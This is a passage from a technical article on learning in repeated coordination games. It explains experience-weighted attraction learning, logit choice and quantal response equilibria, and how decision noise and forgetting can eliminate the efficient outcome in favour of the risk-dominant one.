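# Decision noise and forgetting in repeated coordination games: when learning leads to the risk-dominant option

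## Coordination games and the learning rule

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other's choice. Such a game has at least two stable outcomes, and the players may settle on one even though they agree that another is better for everybody. The usual illustration comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Each member of a hunting party can help the others bring down a stag or leave to catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but the stag hunt fails if the others have gone after hares. Game theorists call a two-option game with this structure a stag hunt. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, find the same structure in team production, some public goods and the "security dilemma" of international relations.

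In standard theory, the basic test of an outcome is whether it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Everyone hunting the stag passes, and so does everyone hunting hares, so the test gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Many theorists have therefore studied how people arrive at an outcome when they play the same game repeatedly and adjust to the results. The learners in these models sometimes choose the option that looks worse to them, and they give old payoffs less weight than recent ones. The question is when these two limits lead them to the safer, poorer outcome.

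### Efficiency and risk in one small game

The conflict appears in a two-player game from *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (Guo, 2023). Each player picks C or D without seeing the other's pick. Each entry is the player's own payoff.

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses C | 4 | −2 |
| Player chooses D | 1 | 2 |

Both players choosing C is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched to D alone would get 1 instead of 4. Both choosing D is also a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switched to C alone would get −2 instead of 2. C is called the efficient option, or often the payoff-dominant one, because both players earn the most when they both choose it.

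The better reply depends on how likely the opponent is to play D. If that probability is p, C earns 4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p on average, and D earns (1 − p) + 2p = 1 + p. The two are equal at p = 3/7, about 43%, and D is the better reply above that. A player should therefore choose C only when at least four-sevenths sure that the other will choose it too. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, C earns 1 and D earns 1.5. In a symmetric two-option game, the risk-dominant option is the one that earns more against such an opponent. Here that is D, although the efficient outcome is for both players to choose C.

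The term comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, in which they tried to select one outcome for every game. A player's deviation loss is what the player forfeits by being the only one to leave an outcome. With two players and two options, the risk-dominant outcome is the one with the larger product of the players' deviation losses. Leaving the C outcome costs each player 3 and leaving the D outcome costs each player 4, so the products are 9 and 16, and D is risk-dominant. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, gives an equivalent test based on the probability of the opponent choosing C that would make a player indifferent between the two options, which here is 4/7 for each player. If the two players' probabilities add up to more than 1, D is risk-dominant.

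This agrees with the coin-tosser test because both players in a symmetric game have the same losses, so comparing products means comparing the losses themselves, 2 − (−2) against 4 − 1. Rearranging gives 1 + 2 against 4 + (−2), and half of each side is what that option earns on average against a coin-tosser. The agreement does not extend far beyond this case. Van Damme and Carlsson show that several selection theories that agree for two players generally give different answers for three or more.

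Risk dominance depends only on the differences between payoffs, whereas efficiency depends on their levels. Adding 3 to both payoffs that a player can get against D raises C's payoff there to 1 and D's to 5. The best replies and the deviation losses of 3 and 4 don't change, so D is still risk-dominant, but it is now also the efficient option.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked efficiency above risk dominance where the two conflict, reasoning that rational players could count on one another to pursue their common interest. Van Damme finds the arguments "not fully convincing", and Harsanyi later gave up the ranking. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the doubt with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people do best if both accept, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90% confident that the stranger will accept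 too. Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that outcome. In the simplest process, a large population plays Guo's game and people gradually switch to whichever option currently has the higher payoff. Everyone ends at D if more than 3/7 of them start with it, and at C if fewer do, so the basin of D covers 4/7 of the possible starting shares. These fractions apply only to this process. For two learners with memories, a starting point is a pair of dispositions, one for each player, and the border between the basins is a curve whose position depends on how they learn.

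### From payoffs to scores, and from scores to choices

Much of this work uses experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a learning rule that Camerer and Ho designed to include several older rules as special cases in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (1999). The player keeps a score for each option, called its attraction. The starting attractions represent the player's leanings before the first round. After every round, the player updates the attractions, which then determine the probability of choosing each option in the next round.

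The step from scores to choices is logit choice. If A(C) and A(D) are the two attractions, the chance of choosing C is

P(C) = exp[λ·A(C)] / (exp[λ·A(C)] + exp[λ·A(D)])

Only the gap between the scores matters. The parameter λ is the learner's accuracy. With a gap of 1 in favour of C, a learner with λ = 1 picks C 73% of the time, and one with λ = 5 does so 99% of the time. At λ = 0 the learner picks each option half the time, whatever the scores. Duncan Luce derived a rule of this form in 1959 from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* that the rule has since been widely used, in neuroscience under the name "softmax" and in game theory as the basis of logit equilibrium, in which everyone's choice probabilities are logit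 replies to everyone else's.

Two features of the rule matter for coordination. First, players make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, because a wider gap in scores lowers the chance of choosing the worse option. Second, the accuracy λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten (once the starting scores are scaled to match), so a value of λ means little unless the currency is stated. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong converted all payoffs to dollars before comparing learning models across seven games.

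One of the update's three ingredients is the decay of old attractions, with the learner keeping only a share φ of them each round. This may reflect plain forgetting, but Camerer and colleagues think a more interesting reason is that people deliberately discard old information when they believe their surroundings are changing. In their "self-tuning" version of EWA, φ depends on how surprising the opponent's behavior is. If an opponent makes the same choice nine times in a row and switches in the tenth round, φ drops to 0.19 (before some smoothing), so the learner discards most of its history just when a long run of coordination breaks.

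The learner also credits the option it did not choose, based on the payoff that option would have given. The weight on these forgone payoffs, η, ranges from 0, where only received payoffs count, to 1, where forgone payoffs count in full. Camerer and Ho call this weight δ.

The last ingredient is a measure of accumulated experience, N, with a parameter κ that governs whether attractions behave like sums or like averages. Together:

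N(t) = φ(1 − κ)·N(t − 1) + 1

A(t) = [φ·N(t − 1)·A(t − 1) + c·π] / N(t)

Here π is the option's payoff in round t, or the payoff it would have given against the opponent's actual choice. The credit c is 1 for the option the player chose and η for the other. In the 1997 working-paper version of *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, Camerer and Ho used a separate decay rate for experience, ρ, which equals φ(1 − κ) in the notation used here.

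### Three rounds by hand

For example, a learner in Guo's game might have φ = 0.8, η = 0.5, κ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and start with N = 1 and attractions of 1 for C and 0 for D. In round 1 both players choose C. The learner receives 4 and would have received 1 from D, which counts half. N rises to 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.4. The attraction of C becomes (0.8 × 1 × 1 + 4) / 1.4 = 3.43, and the attraction of D becomes 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.36. In round 2 the learner stays with C and the opponent plays D, perhaps by mistake. In round 3 both play D.

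| Round | Own choice, other's choice | Credit to C | Credit to D | N | Attraction of C | Attraction of D | Chance of C next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 1 | C, C | 4 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 3.43 | 0.36 | 96% |
| 2 | C, D | −2 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 57% |
| 3 | D, D | −1 | 2 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 1.92 | 16% |

A single D from the opponent cuts the learner's chance of choosing C from near certainty to slightly above 50%. The size of the drop depends on the parameters. With the same first two rounds and η = 0, the chance of C after the opponent's D is 76%, because the learner gives no weight to the payoff of 2 it would have got from D. With η = 1, the chance is 35%. With η back at 0.5 and a learner that keeps only a fifth of its past (φ = 0.2), it is 12%. If that learner plays D in round 3 and the opponent returns to C, its chance of choosing C next rises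 to 62%. A short memory thus makes play shift sharply in both directions, and three rounds are too few to show whether the shifts favour D in the end.

Camerer and colleagues subtract the game's lowest payoff from all payoffs so that none is negative. In Guo's game, this means adding 2 to every payoff. For a learner with η = 1, the shift has no effect because it raises both scores equally. With η below 1, it favours whichever option the learner has been choosing. The chance of C after round 2 rises from 57% to 81%, because a failed attempt at C now has a payoff of 0 instead of −2. It therefore matters for such learners whether a failed attempt at C counts as a punishment or a poor reward, though the game's Nash equilibria are the same in either case.

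### Sums, averages and the older rules

Experience N settles down fast. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, put the time at two or three rounds for many parameter values. From then on the update is simply

A(t) = φ·A(t − 1) + [1 − φ(1 − κ)]·c·π

The bracket equals 1 at κ = 1, so the learner adds up payoffs, and 1 − φ at κ = 0, so the learner averages them. This difference changes what λ means. With φ = 0.8, an option that gives a payoff of 2 every round builds up to a score of 2 under averaging and 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 under summing. The gap between two options' scores also becomes five times as large under summing, so a summing learner with λ = 1 ends up choosing as an averaging learner with λ = 5 would.

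When forgone payoffs count in full, a summing learner's settled behaviour depends on the ratio λ/(1 − φ), its effective accuracy. Faster forgetting by itself therefore makes choice noisier in a summing model, but not in an averaging one. Guo's model is a summing model. Guo leaves out N, reasoning that it has already settled, and uses continuous time with a forgetting rate ψ, so that φ = e^−ψ over one unit of time and effective accuracy is λ/ψ. Pangallo and colleagues write α for 1 − φ and β for λ, and call the inverse ratio α/β "irrationality".

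Setting the parameters to their extremes recovers the rules that came before EWA.

| Learner | η | φ | κ | What the attraction amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reinforcement | 0 | up to 1 | 1 | Sum of payoffs received from the option |
| Averaged reinforcement | 0 | up to 1 | 0 | Running average of payoffs received |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 0 | Expected payoff if the opponent draws from their whole past record |
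| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | between 0 and 1 | 0 | The same, with recent rounds counting more |
| Last-round best reply | 1 | 0 | any | Payoff against the opponent's latest choice |

Reinforcement learning entered experimental game theory largely through Alvin Roth and Ido Erev in the mid-1990s. A reinforcement learner repeats actions that have earned high payoffs and doesn't need to know what the opponent is doing. A belief learner forecasts the opponent's next choice from past choices and responds to that forecast. Fictitious play, a form of belief learning, dates to George Brown in 1951, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *The Theory of Learning in Games* (1998) covers the weighted version. Last-round best reply is named after Cournot, who described it in 1838. Strictly speaking, it also requires a very large λ, because a best reply allows no errors.

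Camerer and Ho showed that a belief learner, which economists had treated as a rival to the reinforcement learner, behaves exactly like a reinforcement learner who credits forgone payoffs in full and averages payoffs. Ignoring starting scores, suppose an opponent in Guo's game has played C, C and D. C would have paid an average of (4 + 4 − 2)/3 = 2. A player who instead estimates that the opponent plays D one time in three expects C to pay 4 − 6/3, which is also 2. Both methods give D a score of 4/3. The parameter η measures where a learner falls between reinforcement and belief learning.

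### Fading of the past, and patience about the future

Discounting has a different meaning in the theory of repeated games, where a discount factor is the weight a player puts on future payoffs. A patient player may accept a loss now to build up cooperation later. The φ in EWA weights past payoffs, and an EWA learner is neither patient nor impatient because it does not look ahead. *Towards a taxonomy* (2021), the published version of the Pangallo paper, states that its players use only single-round strategies and revise them after each round. Such a player never reasons that choosing C today might lead the partner to choose C tomorrow. Camerer and colleagues have an extension with "sophisticated" players who know that others are learning and try to teach them, and these players do consider future payoffs. Under the basic rule, though, a finding that forgetful learners drift to D is not evidence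 about whether impatient people would.

### Three different claims about noise

It is common to read that noise favours the risk-dominant option. The phrase covers three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that noise removes the efficient outcome altogether when errors are large or forgetting is fast. No resting point then remains where both players favour C, so even a pair that starts with a strong preference for C ends up favouring D.

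A more modest claim is that noise widens the range of starting points that lead to D and shrinks the basin of C. Both outcomes remain stable, and which one a pair reaches still depends on its history. A pair with a strong enough attachment to C keeps playing it, but the attachment has to be stronger than accurate learners would need.

The remaining claim is that play spends most of its time at D in the very long run. It applies to models in which random disturbances never stop, so every outcome eventually gives way to another, and outcomes are compared by the share of rounds spent at each. An outcome is stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of long-run play as the disturbances become vanishingly small. Guo points out that such small disturbances are the opposite of the large errors that can remove the efficient outcome. D can be the only stochastically stable outcome even when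 players hardly ever make mistakes and C, once reached, would outlast any experiment.

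## Equations of average play: when inaccurate choice removes the efficient outcome

Whether noise can remove the efficient outcome depends on the rest points of the learning process, which are the pairs of leanings that stop changing once the players reach them. Two learners who choose with some randomness never settle completely, because each round's choices change their scores. Theorists therefore often study a smoothed version of the process, in which scores respond to how often the opponent chooses each option rather than to the opponent's choice in a single round.

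### Replacing choices with frequencies

Suppose the opponent chooses D with probability 0.3. In actual play, the learner sees either a C or a D and updates on that. In the smoothed version, the learner updates on 0.3 of a D and 0.7 of a C. This removes chance, so a given pair of starting attractions always leads to the same result.

Guo takes this step mainly to make the mathematics manageable, but also gives other reasons. A "frequency" can represent the extent of a behaviour, such as how altruistic somebody is, which may change gradually. People without a strong preference may try both options. In 2013, Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer also found in simulations that the smoothed process tracks the random one well in most cases. Pangallo and colleagues describe an experiment that would fit the equations closely, in which players enter many moves before they see any of their opponent's and only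 then update. They also simulated players who update after every round. In coordination games with low noise, these players still settled near one of the two matching outcomes, although chance in the early rounds could determine which.

The step is least safe for very forgetful learners. One example is a learner in Guo's game who counts forgone payoffs in full, remembers only the last round and has λ = 0.5. After the opponent plays D, D's score is 4 higher than C's and the learner chooses D 88% of the time. After the opponent plays C, C's score is 3 higher and the learner chooses D 18% of the time. Two such learners play D in about 60% of rounds in the long run, but the smoothed equations give 76%. The equations apply the logit rule to the average gap in scores, while the real learner applies it to the actual gap in each round. The results differ because the rule is nonlinear.

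Averaging play removes the runs of mistakes that can move a pair of players from one outcome to the other. The equations can therefore show which outcomes exist and which starting points lead to them, but not how much time players spend at each in the very long run.

### The rest points of Guo's game

The simplest case has two identical belief learners, for whom η = 1. Against an opponent who plays D with probability p, D is ahead of C by 7p − 3. Let q be the attraction of D minus the attraction of C. New payoffs add 7p − 3 to q per unit of time, and forgetting removes ψq:

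dq/dt = 7p − 3 − ψq

The two effects balance at q = (7p − 3)/ψ, and the logit rule turns that gap into a probability of choosing D, 1/(1 + exp(−λq)). At a rest point both players must choose D equally often. If one of them chose it more, the other would face the more frequent D and so would choose D more in reply, which is a contradiction. One equation therefore covers both players:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−k(7p − 3))), with k = λ/ψ

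Here k is the effective accuracy. Halving the accuracy has the same effect on the rest points as doubling the forgetting rate, at least in a model that sums payoffs.

Economists already knew the solutions of this equation from a theory without learning. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, considered players who choose based on expected payoffs, but with errors, and who assume that everybody else does the same. They called a set of choice probabilities that reproduces itself under these assumptions a quantal response equilibrium, or a logit equilibrium when the errors are logit. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the condition as consistency between players' beliefs and the error-prone choices that result from them. Guo's belief learners reach the same points just by tracking past play,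 without reasoning about each other's errors. Their effective accuracy k takes the place of λ in McKelvey and Palfrey's theory.

Guo's Proposition 1 shows that play in coordination games settles at a rest point from almost every start, whereas in some other games it can circle forever. When one player leans further toward D, D becomes more attractive to the other player. Mathematicians call a system with this property cooperative. Morris Hirsch proved in 1985 that such systems almost always settle in this way if every player can influence every other, directly or through others, and the scores stay within bounds. Forgetting keeps the scores within bounds because a large score loses more per unit of time than new payoffs can add. The result covers players on any connected network, with any mix of accuracies, forgetting rates and weights on forgone payoffs.

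### How the efficient outcome disappears

Solving the equation numerically gives the following chances of choosing D. Guo plots the cases k = 2 (λ = 1, ψ = 0.5) and k = 0.5 (λ = 0.5, ψ = 1).

| Effective accuracy k | Stable point near C | Dividing point | Stable point favouring D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.001 | 0.42 | above 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.40 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
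| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.515 |

A rest point is stable if a small rise in one player's chance of D leads to a smaller rise in the other's. The ratio of the second rise to the first is 7k·p(1 − p). At k = 2, this ratio is about 0.04 at the point near C and 0.005 at the point near D, so small disturbances die out at both. At the dividing point the ratio is 3.4, so a small disturbance grows until play reaches one of the stable points. If both players start with the same leaning, they move to the point near D when they start above the dividing point and to the point near C when they start below it. For players with different leanings, the border between the two basins passes through the dividing point.

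With perfectly accurate players the dividing point would be 3/7, or 0.43, but at k = 2 it is 0.40. If both players start by choosing D 41% of the time, they end up at D even though C initially earns each of them slightly more (1.54 against 1.41). This small payoff gap moves an error-prone learner only a little away from 50:50, and the settled reply to an opponent who plays D 41% of the time is to play it 44% of the time. The dividing point falls further as accuracy falls, to 0.32 at k = 1 and 0.27 at k = 0.9. In this range noise shrinks the basin of C but does not remove the outcome.

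The efficient outcome disappears when k drops below about 0.87. Suppose, for example, that k = 0.5 and both players begin certain to choose C. C is then ahead by 3 per round, but at this accuracy the settled reply still includes D 18% of the time. Against an opponent who plays D 18% of the time, the reply includes D 30% of the time, and repeating the step gives 39%, 46% and 53%. Each player's errors reduce what C earns for the other, and the narrower gap produces more errors, until D becomes the better reply. The sequence ends at 76%. At k = 2 the same sequence stops almost at once, because the first reply includes D only 0.25% of the time.

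At the threshold, the reply curve just touches the line where both players do the same thing. Solving the rest-point equation together with the tangency condition 7k·p(1 − p) = 1 gives k = 0.866 and p = 0.21, so players at the efficient rest point still choose C 79% of the time just before it disappears. This rest point then merges with the dividing point, both vanish, and play moves to the remaining rest point, where players choose D 96% of the time.

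This kind of change is a fold. Guo calls it a pitchfork, in which one central rest point becomes unstable and splits in two. In a two-option game like this one, a pitchfork requires that neither option have an advantage against a coin-tosser, as in the balanced case for which Pangallo and colleagues derive it. D has such an advantage in Guo's game, so the D point exists at every accuracy and only the C point appears or disappears as accuracy changes. Harris, McCallum and Harré (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, prove that folds and cusps are the only abrupt changes that logit equilibria can undergo in two-player, two-option games. A pitchfork occurs on passing through a cusp with exactly balanced payoffs, and any imbalance turns it into a fold.

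As accuracy falls, the players' preference for C fades gradually to indifference in a pitchfork, whereas in a fold C remains common until the threshold and then drops abruptly. A fold also makes the loss hard to reverse. If a pair at C spends long enough at k = 0.5, its chance of choosing D rises to 76%. When k returns to 2, that chance is far above the dividing point of 0.40, so the pair moves to D and stays there, even though C is again a stable outcome.

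### Very noisy players only lean toward D

The noisiest learners do not reliably coordinate on the safe option, D. At k = 0.5, the only rest point has both players choosing D 76% of the time. If their choices are independent, they match on D in 58% of rounds, match on C in 6% and fail to match in 36%. At k = 0.1, each chooses D 51.5% of the time. They then match on D in 27% of rounds, match on C in 24% and fail to match in the other half, almost the same as if each had tossed a coin.

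In both of these cases, the players coordinate so little that each earns an average of about 1.2 per round, compared with 2 when both always choose D and 4 when both always choose C. Noise removes the efficient outcome and still leaves the players reliably at the safe one only in a fairly narrow range just below k = 0.87. At lower values of k, the efficient outcome is still missing, and coordination of any kind declines as k falls.

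### The ratio of forgetting to accuracy

Pangallo and colleagues place this threshold in a map of all two-player, two-option games. For summing learners, the rest points depend on the share forgotten, α, and the accuracy, β, only through the "irrationality" α/β, which equals 1/k. Two properties of the payoffs complete the map. For a symmetric game, in the notation of Guo's table, they are:

A = ¼ × [(C against C) + (D against D) − (C against D) − (D against C)]

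B = ¼ × [(C against C) + (C against D) − (D against C) − (D against D)]

The parameter A measures how much a player gains from matching. B is half of C's payoff advantage over D against an opponent who picks each option with equal probability. A symmetric game is a coordination game when A is greater than the absolute value of B. In such a game, C is risk-dominant if B is positive, and D if it is negative. Guo's game has A = 7/4 and B = −1/4, so it is a coordination game in which D is risk-dominant.

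In a symmetric game a rest point is stable if

(α/β)·cosh(x)·cosh(y) ≥ |A|

where x and y are half the logarithms of the two players' odds of choosing C. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, equals 1 at even odds and grows as choices become more lopsided. The condition therefore holds most easily when players are forgetful or inaccurate, or when they choose one option nearly all the time. With the strict inequality, and both players choosing D with probability p in Guo's game, it reduces to the earlier requirement that 7k·p(1 − p) be less than 1.

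When B = 0, a second stable outcome exists only if |A| is greater than α/β. For the value of A in Guo's game, this requires k above 4/7, or about 0.57. The game's actual threshold is higher, at 0.87, because D's advantage against an opponent who chooses between C and D with equal probability makes C harder to sustain. Like λ, the threshold depends on the units of the payoffs, so multiplying all the payoffs by ten would lower it to 0.087.

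In another game from the same paper, players get 6 each for matching on the first option, 1 each for matching on the second and nothing for failing to match. A is 7/4, as in Guo's game, but B is +5/4. With α/β = 1, only the outcome that pays 6 remains. Solving the equation for this game shows that the outcome that pays 1 remains only if effective accuracy is at least about 4.4. The first option is both efficient and risk-dominant here, so noise helps the players by removing the poorer outcome. Noise removes the efficient outcome only when the efficient option is not risk-dominant.

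The rest of the map shows how unusual coordination games are in having something to lose. With a large enough α/β, learners in any of these games end up near random play. With a small one, the result depends on the game:

- If one option is clearly better, as in the prisoner's dilemma, play converges to a single point close to the Nash equilibrium.
- If the players want to match, there are several stable points, each close to a Nash equilibrium.
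- If one player wants to match and the other does not, as in matching pennies, play may cycle or become chaotic.

Even the stable points of accurate learners are only close to the Nash equilibria. Pangallo and colleagues prove that with any forgetting, always choosing the same option is never a stable outcome, because forgetting keeps the attractions finite, which leaves some chance of choosing the other option. In Guo's game at k = 2, that chance is about three in a thousand at the stable point near C.

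### Why the result holds on any network

Guo's Proposition 2 extends well beyond the case of two identical belief learners. The players may sit on any connected network, where each plays the game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. They may differ from one another and give any weight to forgone payoffs. If C is efficient and D is risk-dominant, then once accuracy is low enough or forgetting is fast enough, all players have a higher score for D than for C at every stable rest point. This result holds wherever the players start, even if they all strongly favour C at first.

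The proof begins by bounding how strongly a player can favour C. Let q again be D's attraction minus C's, so that a player who favours C has a negative q. Because payoffs are finite, new payoffs can push q down at a rate of at most some M. Forgetting pulls q back toward zero at the rate ψ|q|. If q is below −M/ψ, forgetting outweighs any possible push and q rises, so no rest point can lie below −M/ψ. For two belief learners in the running example, M is 3, the most by which C's payoff can exceed D's.

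Guo sets the bound at four times the efficient payoff for each neighbour, which is too small for some payoffs that meet the proposition's assumptions. If players get 4 for matching on C, 3 for matching on D, −98 for playing D against C and −100 for playing C against D, C can earn 102 more than D, but the formula allows a difference of only 16. The proof still holds because it needs only a finite bound.

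Noise enters through the logit rule, which depends on λq. For players who favour C, the size of λq is at most λM/ψ, which approaches zero as λ falls or ψ grows. Every player who still favours C must then be choosing almost at random, however strong their original attachment was.

Risk dominance does the rest. Suppose that a player and all of the player's neighbours are choosing almost at random. D earns more than C against such neighbours, so new payoffs push q up. The push is approximately

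(number of neighbours) × (1 + η)/2 × (D's advantage against a coin-tosser)

The middle factor appears because a player who chooses at random credits each option in full half the time and with weight η the other half. This factor is at least one-half, even for a pure reinforcement learner, so inattention to forgone payoffs can weaken the upward push on q but not reverse it. When q is negative, forgetting also raises it, so q cannot settle at or below zero.

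Some neighbours might already favour D strongly instead of choosing at random. This strengthens the argument, because in a coordination game D becomes more attractive the more the neighbours play it. Every player must therefore have a positive q at every rest point.

The proposition concerns a limit and gives no threshold for a particular game. It also shows only that players favour D, not that they usually choose it. As accuracy goes to zero, their choices approach 50:50 even though D's score remains higher.

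Guo's example has six belief learners, and its numbers are consistent with a network of two triangles joined by a single link. Two players who match on C get 3 each, and two who match on D get 2 each. If they don't match, the one who chose C gets −5 and the one who chose D gets 0. When every player has accuracy λ = 2 and forgetting rate ψ = 0.5, the network can settle on all C or all D. With λ = 0.06 and the same forgetting rate, it has one stable point, where the four players with two neighbours choose D 78% of the time and the two players with three neighbours choose it 86% of the time. The better-connected players add up payoffs from more games, which widens the gap between their scores for C and D and has much the same effect as higher accuracy.

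### When accuracy rises slowly from zero

So far each learner has had a fixed accuracy, but people may make fewer errors as they gain experience. In *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, Zhang (2012) notes that estimates of λ usually rise during an experiment. If a pair starts from random play and its accuracy rises slowly enough for the scores to keep up, it will stay close to a gradually moving logit equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that for almost every game this path leads from random play to one particular Nash equilibrium as errors disappear, so it can be used to choose among equilibria.

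In Guo's game the path leads to D. The chance of choosing D starts at 50% and rises to 76% at k = 0.5 and 98% at k = 1. The efficient rest point appears at k = 0.87, when players on the path already choose D 96% of the time, and the path never connects with it. Accurate players could sustain C, but players on this path reach D while choice is still too inaccurate for anyone to sustain C.

The path cannot cross to the other side because, to reach C, it would have to pass through p = 0.5. Players choose each option half the time only if the two options earn the same, but against an opponent who chooses both equally often, D earns 0.5 more. The argument holds for any smooth response rule, logit or otherwise, that both players share, that depends on payoffs alone and that favours the better-paid option. In symmetric two-option coordination games, the path therefore leads to the risk-dominant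 option under a wide range of assumptions about errors.

Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, made the broader claim that the path leads to the risk-dominant outcome in all two-player, two-option games, so long as better-paid options are chosen more often. Zhang found an error in the proof. Turocy had used the condition that, for both players, an option is the better one against an opponent who picks each option half the time. This is stricter than the comparison of products that defines risk dominance, and the two can differ when the players have different payoffs. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) published the correction in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showing that the path need not select the risk-dominant outcome, even with ordinary logit errors.

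The following game, built from Zhang's conditions, is an example. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 26, 8 | 0, 5 |
| Row plays D | 0, 0 | 14, 7 |

Both players prefer matching on C to matching on D, so C is efficient. If only one player deviates from the C outcome, the row player loses 26 or the column player loses 3, and the product of these losses is 78. The corresponding losses at the D outcome are 14 and 7, with a product of 98, so D is risk-dominant. The logit path nevertheless leads to C.

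This happens because row has larger payoff differences, so if both players have the same λ, row responds to payoffs sooner as λ rises. Against an opponent who chooses each option half the time, row does better with C (13 versus 7) and column does better with D (6 versus 4). When λ reaches about 0.14, row chooses C 70% of the time and column is indifferent between the options. As λ rises further, column also prefers C. Comparing products of deviation losses doesn't reflect this effect. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten multiplies both products by ten and leaves risk dominance unchanged, but it makes that player respond at a much lower λ.

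Zhang and Hofbauer obtain an exact rule for the logarithmic game, an error model that John Harsanyi introduced in 1973. The path leads to the outcome with the larger sum of square roots of the players' deviation losses. In the example, the rule selects C, whose sum is 6.83 (√26 +√3), over D, whose sum is 6.39 (√14 + √7). Zhang compares this model with logit errors and with errors drawn from normal, Cauchy, exponential and uniform distributions. The border between games that lead to one outcome and games that lead to the other is very similar in all six cases, and the square-root rule is a good approximation throughout. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, use another method to reach essentially the same result for a broad class of response rules that treat players and options alike. The shape of the errors therefore matters mainly for games close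 to the border, while a difference in stakes can change the outcome in many others.

Some restriction on errors is still necessary. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that if the noise can differ freely from option to option, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any game. The result for symmetric games depends on assuming that people choose the higher-paying option more often.

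The path also has limits as an account of learning. A pair that begins at k = 2 with a strong attachment to C is not on the path and will stay at C. In some games, though not Guo's, the path bends back, so a pair could follow it only if its accuracy fell for a while before rising again. A pair whose accuracy only rises would have to jump to another equilibrium.

A third option can change the destination even if nobody has a good reason to choose it. Zhang starts with a symmetric game in which the first option pays 5 when matched and 2 otherwise, and the second pays 4 when matched and 1 otherwise. The first option is both efficient and risk-dominant, and the path leads to it. He then adds a third option that always earns less than the second:

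| Own choice | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The path now leads to the second option. At very low accuracy, players choose all three options about equally often, and against an opponent who does this, the second option earns 4 on average while the first earns 2.33. By the time players are accurate, they have largely stopped choosing the third option, but most of them already choose the second, which makes the second the better reply.

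## Equations of average play: what forgetting and inattention change

In Guo's model, where learners add up their payoffs, faster forgetting can remove the efficient outcome, just as less accurate choice can. If learners average their payoffs instead, forgetting doesn't change which outcomes exist. The efficient outcome also depends on how much attention learners pay to forgone payoffs and on how much they differ from one another.

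### When forgetting acts like inaccuracy

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, give the long-run value of experience N as 1/[1 − φ(1 − κ)]. For a learner who counts forgone payoffs in full, the attraction A of an option that pays π on average then stops changing when the amount forgotten equals the amount added:

(1 − φ)·A = [1 − φ(1 − κ)]·π

The logit rule multiplies attractions by λ. In the long run, the learner therefore responds to average payoffs with an effective accuracy of

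k = λ[1 − φ(1 − κ)]/(1 − φ)

The same formula can be written as λ[1 + κφ/(1 − φ)], so memory matters in proportion to κ. It reduces to λ/(1 − φ) for a summing learner and to λ for an averaging one. With λ = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Share of old attraction kept, φ | Summing, κ = 1 | Halfway, κ = 0.5 | Averaging, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

The efficient outcome of Guo's two-player game requires k above about 0.87. Two summing learners can therefore sustain it if they keep 90% of their attractions but not if they keep 60%, and the threshold is φ = 0.77. Two averaging learners choose D 54% of the time in both cases, because their choices are too noisy to sustain C at any φ. They could do so at every φ if their λ were 2.

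Pangallo and colleagues note that forgetting still sets the speed of learning for averaging learners. At λ = 2, a small disturbance near the efficient outcome takes about seven rounds to halve if φ = 0.9, and about one and a half rounds if φ = 0.6.

The result for summing learners also holds for more than two players and for choice rules other than logit. Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013), in *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games*, study learners who choose the mix of options with the highest expected score, minus a penalty for lopsided mixes. Logit choice corresponds to one such penalty. At a rest point, the forgetting rate multiplies the penalty, so forgetful players act as though they faced a larger penalty for committing to a single option. The rest points at which players use every option are quantal response equilibria with an accuracy of one divided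 by the forgetting rate. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) gives a similar result for Q-learning, a computer science method whose variants include EWA, with an "exploration rate" in place of inaccuracy.

### Is a fading memory a sum or an average?

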